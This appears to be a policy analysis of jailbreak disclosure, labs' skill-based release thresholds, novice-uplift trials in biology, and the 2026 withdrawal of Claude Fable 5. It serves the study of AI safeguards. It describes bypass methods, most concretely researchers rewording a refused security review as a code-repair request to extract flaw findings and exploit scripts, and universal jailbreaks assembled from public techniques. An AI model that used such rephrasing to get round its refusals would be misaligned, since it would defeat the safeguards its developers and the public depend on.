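A fix to a hosted model reaches all users at once, so they don't need 30 days to install it. But the fix may be a filter that recognises only the reported wording, and publishing the exploit would then show readers what to rephrase. Before agreeing to publish, the finder and the developer could test a range of variations to check that the fix blocks the underlying technique.

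Jailbreaks for some models may also be so common that keeping one secret achieves little. Ablon similarly argues that a low rate of rediscovery may mean a software product has a great many flaws, in which case fixing one gives only modest protection. In FAR.AI's test, about one in 16 random combinations of public techniques was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. An attacker who never sees a particular jailbreak for such a model can soon find another. The public would learn more from hearing that the safeguards are weak than from seeing any one prompt, and the finder can report the weakness without publishing the prompt.

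A jailbreak may also work on models from several companies. If one company fixes it and lets the finder publish, attackers can try it on the other companies' models. Software makers have had the same problem. Project Zero made a rare exception to its disclosure deadline for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that affected processors from several manufacturers, and disclosure took 216 days. A longer embargo gives slow developers more time to fix the jailbreak, but it also gives outsiders more time to find it. If finding it takes little skill, that is a reason to set a firm disclosure date for every company.

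A fix for an open-weight model may never reach existing copies. An embargo can still help the developer protect its next model or give companies that host the current one time to add filters. It does less to stop attackers who run their own copies, because people with some technical skill can retrain the model to remove its refusals and share the result with beginners. Someone who already has such a version gains little from a jailbreak.

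### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Gleave said OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid them to reveal even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without consent. OpenAI's non-disclosure terms cover all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

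Unlike an embargo, this kind of confidentiality agreement has no end date. Long secrecy makes sense for a jailbreak recipe that a beginner could use to get help with a weapon, because a slightly different version may still work after a fix. But these agreements cover easy and difficult jailbreaks alike, and they restrict general descriptions as well as recipes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that it is unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. CERT/CC advises anyone reporting a software flaw to consider the legal effects of such an agreement first, and VulnCheck refuses to take part in programmes that prohibit publication.

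Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks differently. Alongside the draft CJS scale, it opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, but anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to pressure on Anthropic after the US government's intervention over Fable 5, rather than to the severity of the risks. Another possible reason is that many hacking techniques are also useful to defenders, while few people have a legitimate use for instructions for making a chemical weapon.

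Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting vulnerabilities. Google says fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it asks users to report bad answers through buttons in the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both may be right about different jailbreaks. But even if a fix takes a year, the company should extend the deadline rather than refuse the report. Researchers also can't use a button for rating one answer to explain a technique that works on hundreds of questions.

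SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Without a response or a deadline, a researcher can only give up or publish something dangerous.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard (developers now mostly grade their own), and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. A limited embargo would give developers reasonable time to fix the problem. Researchers could then publish their work with credit and receive a bounty funded by the developers. Until such a body exists, they want companies to narrow their non-disclosure agreements. Prompts and harmful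 outputs would stay secret, but researchers could describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period.

The proposal separates the two kinds of skill reasonably well, because a general description warns people without giving beginners instructions. But a clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many models at once, making it an attractive target for theft. It would also need developers to cooperate. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a developer may prefer to ignore reports, because a written record of a known risk could help somebody sue the developer later.

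Part of a system for reporting AI flaws already exists. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC for coordination. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, had called for a broader system with standard report forms, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a way to pass reports to all affected developers.

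Hardly any of these rules and proposals tie the publication date to attacker skill. CERT/CC and Project Zero shorten their deadlines for flaws under attack, and the clearinghouse would base its embargo on the time needed for a fix. Under Anthropic's cyber channel, a researcher and the company could consider skill when they agree on a date, but the known terms don't require it. The Linux kernel's rule comes closest, but the use of AI is a crude measure of difficulty. The rule would treat a flaw found with AI as public even if only a strong model could find it.

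### The cryptography statement of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed weaknesses of that kind in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found flaws in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and exact discovery timelines, and restricted access to the findings. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

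The attacks were presumably very hard to discover, since it took some of the most capable models in existence. But two companies managed it within months of each other, and they noted in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Nobody outside the companies has published how difficult the attacks would be to reproduce. Turning a mathematical attack into software may take a specialist, but anyone with enough computing power could then run the program.

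A warning is more useful here than with a jailbreak, because owners of affected systems can switch to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the switch for their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods now would help attackers far more than defenders, who don't need to understand a weakness to replace the cryptography. Still, the warning may lower the skill needed for discovery a little, since other researchers now know there is something to find, and naming the algorithms would lower it further.

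Withholding those names also had a drawback. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) describes an "information vacuum" that filled with speculation, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a confusing order of announcements. On 30 November, Anthropic reported a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, which the joint statement later described as unrelated. Two days later, the US National Security Agency called for faster upgrades because of private disclosures from AI companies, and in a separate statement it and two other government bodies denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply, and even security experts struggled to judge the danger. Organisations also can't tell which systems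 to upgrade first if they don't know which algorithms are weak.

Anthropic had been more open in July, when disclosure carried less risk. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so even readers who could reproduce them could not use them to break into anything.

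The December statement set no date for publishing the methods. A 90-day deadline from that day would have expired in early March 2027, possibly before the companies had finished upgrading their own systems. Organisations still planning to take several years to upgrade would be exposed for much longer. An open-ended embargo protects them only until someone less careful finds the same mathematics.

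## Skill thresholds in decisions to release a model

Unlike a finder deciding when to disclose a known exploit, a developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows which exploits people will find. The largest developers base this decision partly on published frameworks that set capability thresholds and list the protections a model needs once it reaches them. Several thresholds depend on the skill of the people the model could help.

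### Whom the thresholds name

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain potentially catastrophic weapons and use them. It reaches the higher one if a "well-resourced team" could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Such a team might, for example, have millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities.

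At the lower threshold, Anthropic commits to maintaining what it calls ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, continual testing for jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says Anthropic commits to these protections whatever its competitors do. At the higher threshold, Anthropic extends them to more kinds of use.

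Anthropic also recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. It does not promise to meet that standard if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI develops.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) has two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it meaningfully helps "novice" actors create known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". A model is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

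OpenAI's thresholds for hacking don't specify who the attacker is. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to carrying out attacks on a large scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI rated none of its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol above High. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, it rated a model Critical for the first time. It had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI can still release a Critical model, but only with stronger safeguards.

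OpenAI's wording may soon change. In May 2026, the company still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), but by August it was rewriting the document, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. It also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough.

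In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind defines the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by the actor's resources instead of training. The threshold covers help to actors with low to medium resources, which could include a biologist with a PhD and little money, whom a novice standard would leave out. The threshold for hacking does not specify an actor.

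Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, although the company runs classifiers against it. Its other thresholds concern sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. So the attacker's skill has no formal role in any of the three companies' thresholds for hacking, and it has one in all three sets of rules on biology only if we count resources as a kind of skill.

The thresholds also don't specify how many people a model has to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the High level for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among a million novices, that range runs from 100 people to a million. It would affect the result of the expected-harm formula more than most of the inputs researchers argue about.

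OpenAI defines its baseline more precisely, measuring a model's help relative to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's higher threshold uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. These fixed dates avoid the moving baseline of the draft CJS scale.

### Why capability and safeguards belong together

The biology thresholds concern subject skill. A model that reaches one can supply so much knowledge that its user needs little of their own. The developer can then either remove the knowledge or make it hard to extract. Safeguards make extraction harder by raising the reproduction skill an attacker needs. A release is defensible only if the developer considers both the model's knowledge and its safeguards, since good safeguards may make a very knowledgeable model safe to release, while even a modest model may be dangerous without any.

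Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 novices and one expert attempt an attack with a model each year. Unrestricted help from the model would add 4 percentage points to a novice's chance of success and 10 to the expert's. Safeguards keep 99% of novices from getting that help, but only 20% of experts.

| Situation | Added successes by novices | Added successes by experts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
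| A year without safeguards | 4 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| A year with working safeguards | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Two weeks in which everyone has a working jailbreak | 0.15 | Less than 0.01 | About 0.16 |

Novices cause almost all of the added harm when a model has no safeguards, which is why the thresholds are defined in terms of novices. Safeguards reduce that harm, and experts cause two-thirds of what remains. More harm occurs in two weeks with a public jailbreak than in a year in which the safeguards work. A developer would therefore have a weak case for releasing such a model if it had measured its safeguards only once, before release, and had no way to fix them quickly.

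The table assumes that people who attempt an attack are as good at jailbreaking as they are at biology. They may not be. A skilled jailbreaker with no scientific training would get through safeguards that stop a professor. The table also treats help as something a person either gets or doesn't. Making a biological weapon takes months, during which an attacker would keep running into new problems. Someone who copied a few answers before the developer blocked a jailbreak would still lack help with the problems that came up later. In line with this, Anthropic recommends that the industry use safeguards that are hard to get past "reliably, sustainably", which is a lower bar than stopping every jailbreak. In hacking, where an attack may take an afternoon, one successful jailbreak can be enough.

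Anthropic's commitment is vaguer on this point. "At least as robust" as the first Constitutional Classifiers could mean that the same attacks fail, or that attackers with current tools have to work as hard as attackers did in 2025. Attackers now have much better models to help them search for jailbreaks, so a classifier could block the same attacks and still take less skill to defeat than the first ones did in 2025.

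### Novices in a laboratory

The most direct way to find out whether a model supplies subject skill is to give the model to people without that skill and see what they can do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that did this in a real laboratory. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial, which had 153 participants and is the one CSIS cites in its guide.

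The participants had little laboratory experience, and 81% were undergraduates. Active Site gave 76 of them internet access without AI models, and 77 internet access plus the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. From June to August 2025, each person worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks, which together resembled the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus they made is not known to cause disease. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use.

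The three core tasks in the process were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five people without (6.6%) completed all three. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that the models cut people's chances by three-quarters or multiplied them by more than two and a half (the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62).

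The partial results favour the models. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people succeeded with a model and 55% without, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and those with a model succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people in the AI group completed the step. From all the data pooled, they estimate that the models raised success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the main result.

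If the factor of 1.4 is right, models from that period would have increased the expected harm from novices by about 40%, assuming the number of novices who tried stayed the same. That increase is modest compared with the sudden surge of amateur attackers that some people fear. But more novices may try if they believe a chatbot will guide them, and a trial can't measure that effect.

### Novices at a computer

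A study from the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. The study, done for the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems. Some were multiple-choice and others required programming, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest set. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy alternated between working with AI models and without them. The other 47, who had a science background and could program, mostly did one task each, either with AI models or without them.

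Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had attempted. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, which makes this comparison less impressive.

The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so some participants evidently ignored good advice or failed to ask for it. This suggests that studies of current users underestimate what novices could achieve if they had more practice with the models or trusted them more.

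Nearly 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This would mean the skill needed to reproduce an exploit was close to zero for most 2025 models. But some participants had experience writing prompts, and only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under its stricter ASL-3 protections. The result is therefore strong evidence about models that relied mainly on training to refuse, but weak evidence about models with dedicated classifiers.

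### Why the results differ

The age of the models can't explain the gap, since both studies used models from around the middle of 2025. Safeguards can't explain it either, because Active Site found the smaller effect with the classifiers switched off.

The tasks explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. In the computer study, participants could often succeed by copying a correct answer from the model. In the laboratory trial, participants with the right instructions still had to handle the cells without contaminating them and notice when something looked wrong. Participants in both groups of that trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because they could watch somebody do the work.

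The models also often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These mistakes mattered more in the laboratory than they would on a test of separate questions, because many laboratory steps depend on earlier ones and one error can set the work back a week.

The way the studies measured success also widened the gap. Completing a whole process is all-or-nothing, and few people did it, while accuracy on many questions reflects small improvements. Hong and colleagues' data look more like the computer study's when measured by single steps instead of finished processes.

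The trial's results may not hold for newer models. A better model can avoid mistakes in a DNA sequence, but it can't correct a user's clumsy handling unless it can watch through a camera. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the trial ended, and developers have released several generations of models since. Large human trials will always lag behind new models, so a company that waited for one before each release would release very few models.

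### Developers' own trials

Companies run smaller, faster tests. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic gave novices extended access to Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and had them work on how they would acquire biological weapons. The trials showed notable uplift, which contributed to the decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

Earlier trials of this kind typically had only eight to ten participants. Suppose three of five people succeed with a model and one of five succeeds without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

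When evidence is this limited, the burden of proof largely determines the outcome. A company that waits for a trial to prove uplift will often add safeguards too late, while one that adds them unless it can rule uplift out will sometimes put them on a harmless model. In August 2026 OpenAI applied the more cautious rule to hacking capabilities. It announced that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, and it slowed the release before finishing its assessment.

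### Do novice thresholds overlook experts?

A common objection to novice thresholds is that they focus on the wrong people. Few beginners could finish a biological weapon even with good advice, while a trained biologist might need help with only one or two steps.

When a task has many difficult steps, a model can add more risk by helping experts than by helping novices. Suppose that making a dangerous virus takes ten such steps. A novice gets each one right 30% of the time alone and 50% with a model, and a biologist 80% alone and 90% with a model. The novice's chance of completing all ten rises from about 6 in a million to 1 in 1,000, while the biologist's rises from 11% to 35%. The novice's chance grows 165-fold and the biologist's only about threefold, but the increase is 24 percentage points for the biologist and a tenth of a point for the novice. About 250 novices would have to try for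 every biologist before the model's help to novices did as much harm. A trial with 150 novices would most likely record no successes with or without the model, and a developer might conclude that the model was safe.

One reply is that novices outnumber biologists by far more than 250 to one. This is a sufficient answer only if the two groups are about equally willing to attack, and Righetti's estimates assume they are not.

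Safeguards added to a model because it could help novices also apply to experts. If the model has classifiers, for example, a biologist has to get past them too. This helps address the risk from skilled users once a model has crossed the lower threshold, which is based on help to novices. But a weaker model that gives substantial help to trained people and not to beginners may never get those safeguards.

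The frameworks also have separate thresholds for experts, but these concern new weapons, and Anthropic's describes a team with millions of dollars. The March 2025 version of Anthropic's threshold referred to "moderately resourced state programs" (Anthropic, 2026). A single trained biologist who wants to make a known virus falls between the two thresholds in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks.

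Blocking help that would be useful only to experts would hurt vaccine research more than almost any other kind of filter, because nearly everybody who asks an expert-level question about viruses is a scientist with a legitimate purpose. It would also do less to prevent misuse, because many experts could work out the answer without a model.

The objection seems right about the tests but weaker about the safeguards. Developers could keep the novice thresholds but also run their trials with graduate students in biology, for whom advice is more likely to make the difference between failure and success. If a model greatly helped the students, that would be an early warning that it might soon help people with less training.

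The distinction between novices and experts is becoming less important in hacking. If an agent can find and exploit a flaw without a person guiding each step, the user's knowledge of hacking hardly affects the result. It is therefore reasonable for OpenAI's thresholds to describe what the model can do instead of whom it helps. But meeting the condition "with the right tools and access" may still require some skill. If only a specialist can set up the tools, the model is dangerous mainly when experts use it, until somebody packages the tools for others, as has already happened with attack frameworks such as Artex.

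### Who is a novice?

The frameworks and studies define "novice" differently, so a result for one kind of novice may not apply to another.

| Source | Who counts as a novice |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
| Anthropic, which avoids the word | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree |
| Hong and colleagues | People with minimal laboratory experience; half were in biological fields and 18% in the humanities or other non-science subjects |
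| Zhang and colleagues | People who report little or no experience of complex biological experiments; some had experience in writing prompts |
| Clymer and colleagues | People with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 |

A novice as Anthropic defines one may have a degree in physics or in microbiology, which would prepare them very differently for growing a virus. OpenAI's threshold requires a relevant background, which suggests some knowledge of biology or chemistry. Some participants in Active Site's trial had less training than either company's threshold assumes, so the trial may understate how much a model helps the people those thresholds describe.

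Hong and colleagues found no sign that the models helped people with more biology experience any more or less than others in the cell-growing task. But 84% of participants scored 10 or less out of 30 for experience, so the comparison provides little evidence about someone with a master's degree.

The definitions of a novice also mix different parts of the skill floor. A philosophy graduate who has spent a year testing chatbots has no subject skill but is skilled at prompting. Zhang and colleagues' study counts this person as a novice, though they would be far better than most people at getting past safeguards. Researchers could avoid the confusion by reporting subject experience and prompting experience separately, along with money and access to a laboratory.

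### Wider filters

A developer whose model has crossed a threshold can set its classifiers to block more requests, as with Fable 5's safety margin. Because harmful requests are rare, many of the additional blocked requests may be harmless ones from ordinary users.

Suppose that users send 10 million questions about biology, of which 100 are part of an attempt to do harm. A narrow filter blocks 90 of the harmful questions and 0.5% of the harmless ones, or about 50,000. A wider filter blocks 98 harmful questions and 3% of the harmless ones, or about 300,000. The wider filter therefore stops eight more harmful questions but also blocks about 250,000 more harmless ones. It could still be the better choice if one of those eight questions would have led to an epidemic, but not if the people asking them had no chance of succeeding.

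Users also object to how a filter works. Two days after Fable 5's launch, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was changing course after criticism for quietly downgrading certain requests. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a critical commentary, argued that one misplaced element in an otherwise comprehensive policy can discredit the whole safety process.

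Hiding refusals has a security benefit, because an attacker who sees a refusal knows the attempt failed and can try something else. Automated searches for jailbreaks depend on that feedback. But a chemist who receives a poor answer without explanation can't tell whether the model is weak or a filter has degraded the answer, and so has no reason to apply for an exemption. Since honest users vastly outnumber attackers, open refusals are probably better in most fields.

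### Vetted access

A developer can remove some restrictions for users it has vetted instead of applying the same filter to everyone. Anthropic did this by offering Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, to what Quartz (2026) calls "a separately vetted set of organizations".

Separate versions are needed because the model's skill at hacking is as useful to defenders as to attackers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows. A defender can use that exploit to check whether a patch works. OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its models for hacking only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners.

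In 2024 Anthropic planned to judge applicants by how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their intended use was. When Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, the company had no timeline for a standard way to apply. By November, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access to its successor, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Vetting makes access depend on who users are instead of how skilled they are, so a leaked jailbreak doesn't give outsiders the less restricted model. It also makes a broad filter on the public model less of a burden, because professionals it blocks can seek access to the less restricted one.

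Vetting users works best against novices, whom the filters already stop fairly well. A biologist with a university post and bad intentions would look like an ideal applicant. The risk is smaller than with open access, because the developer knows who the users are and can monitor what they do, but the remaining risk is concentrated among the people who could do the most damage. Attackers may also steal a vetted user's account. Independent researchers and small hospitals may struggle to qualify, although they need good defensive tools as much as banks do.

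### Delay and the November 2026 pause

A developer can hold back a model if its safeguards are not good enough. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its staff were heavily using a model stronger than Mythos 5 for coding and other work, and that it had no plans to release this model outside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) calls it "Model 2". Keeping a model internal almost completely removes the danger from outside novices, unless someone steals the weights. The danger from insiders and from the model itself remains.

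In November Anthropic applied the same idea to new frontier models in general. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the models' general release until it could improve its misuse classifiers, because these "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

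The release pause has no announced length. In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the first stage of building a model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that this delay was meant mainly to allow time to secure model weights and improve alignment. Johnson's article treats the pause and the delay as one, which makes the release pause appear to end in January.

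This is the clearest recent case of a developer judging capability and safeguards together. Anthropic decided that a more capable model needs better classifiers, without announcing that its existing ones had become worse. This follows from the expected-harm formula, because if each person who gets past the classifiers can do more damage, fewer people can be allowed past them for the same total harm. The pause covers only general release, so Anthropic could still offer the model to vetted users first.

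Anthropic has not said what standard the classifiers have to meet. It could be a number of expert hours, a success rate for automated attacks, or the judgement of a few executives. Without a published standard, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the company released the model because the classifiers had improved enough or because it didn't want to wait any longer.

A pause by one company also prevents less harm if others offer similar models with weaker protection. Amodei wrote that the leading US companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", so attackers may find the same help elsewhere within a few months. A pause can still be worthwhile if it gives defenders time to prepare, or if competitors follow the example, as Amodei hopes.

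### Open weights

All of these options depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. When a developer publishes the weights, filters that run as separate systems no longer apply unless the user installs them. One skilled user can also retrain the model to stop refusing and share the result with everyone else.

For an open model, a developer should therefore assume that the skill needed to reproduce an exploit will fall to almost nothing, and base the release decision on what the model can do without safeguards. Active Site's trial is a better guide to open models than to hosted ones, because its participants used models with the classifiers switched off. A developer could also train away the refusals before release, give that version to novices or graduate students, and publish the weights only if the model adds little to what they can do. It could also leave dangerous material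 out of the training data, which removes the knowledge instead of hiding it, although a determined user might add the material back.

Some barriers remain. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many people will use them through a hosting company, which can add its own filters and close accounts. But attackers can look for a host that does neither.

Despite these risks, open weights have benefits. Defenders can use an open model on confidential data without sending it to another company, and researchers can study it in ways that a hosted model doesn't allow. If an equally capable open model already exists, another one also adds little to what attackers can do. This last argument needs the same care as the moving baseline of the CJS scale, since a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could end far above any threshold.

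Mistakes are also much harder to correct with open weights. A developer that underestimates how much a hosted model helps novices can tighten the filters, limit access or take the model offline within hours, but it can do none of this to copies that people have already downloaded.

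## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to halt access to Claude Fable 5 because of a jailbreak that took almost no skill. It had never before done this to an AI model that the public was already using widely. Anthropic and the government disagreed about uplift, or whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they couldn't already get elsewhere, but neither claimed that it was hard to use.

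### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, along with Mythos 5, the version for selected partners, which has fewer safeguards. In the month before, Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards against hacking. Participants in a public contest made about 100,000 attempts to get past the safeguards, according to SC Media. They found two narrow jailbreaks, both for simple tasks that defenders also need, but no universal one. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

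By Thursday, Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the safeguards, and Amazon had told Anthropic. That day, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else and then described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies also contacted officials, Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

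At about 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, an Anthropic source told Axios. The company left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

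### What the Amazon researchers did

The fullest public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Moussouris describes the test in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but provided repairs when the researchers asked for those instead. The researchers then manually turned the output, in several steps, into scripts that test whether a repair works.

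Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses in somebody else's code. Moussouris also said that the test scripts could be turned into demonstration attacks (Washington Examiner, *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026). On 30 June, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case the model itself had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But the report described no new flaws in real software.

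This was a jailbreak, though possibly a harmless one. Moussouris argues that it wasn't a bypass, because defenders need a model that can repair code and test the repairs. She is right that the request was ordinary, but Anthropic had set Fable 5 to refuse security reviews, and rewording the request got much of the same information out of it.

Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, took a similar view of the severity. According to GeekWire, he told the Wall Street Journal that the report showed Fable 5 finding bugs in at least four programs, but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information".

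Amazon has said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem. The public doesn't know how severe Amazon's researchers thought the finding was.

### The government's account

Lutnick wrote in his 12 June letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he didn't explain which military uses the models made possible.

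David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X the next day that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) summarises Sacks's account, in which Amodei said the risk wasn't serious and refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said that officials had given it no details in their first call.

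Officials appear to have thought the jailbreak was far more powerful than Moussouris did. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which relies largely on officials, describes a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Nobody who has publicly described Amazon's report mentions anything like that.

According to CyberScoop, the administration also reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too. They surely could, but the ease of the jailbreak matters least for these adversaries, because a military intelligence service has people who could reproduce a difficult one as well. If the administration feared state hackers, the case for the order depended almost entirely on what they would gain from the jailbreak.

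An official told Axios that other companies' models weren't a national security threat because they were less capable than Mythos. That reasoning would justify the order if the jailbreak gave people access to the abilities that set Mythos apart.

### Anthropic's account

On the evening of the order, Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. In the demonstration it had reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find without a bypass.

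Anthropic published more detailed results on 30 June. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic listed, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one demonstration exploit.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter supporting the company. They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris noted that her fellow signatories hadn't read Amazon's report, so the letter is evidence about what other models can do, not about what the researchers found.

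Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the Amazon report didn't demonstrate any uplift, but weaker evidence that the technique couldn't provide any. Known flaws and planted flaws are fairly easy targets, so a strong model and a weak one may both find all of them. A better test would be to ask Fable 5 to repair code whose flaws weaker models miss, and see whether it fixes them. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in the report.

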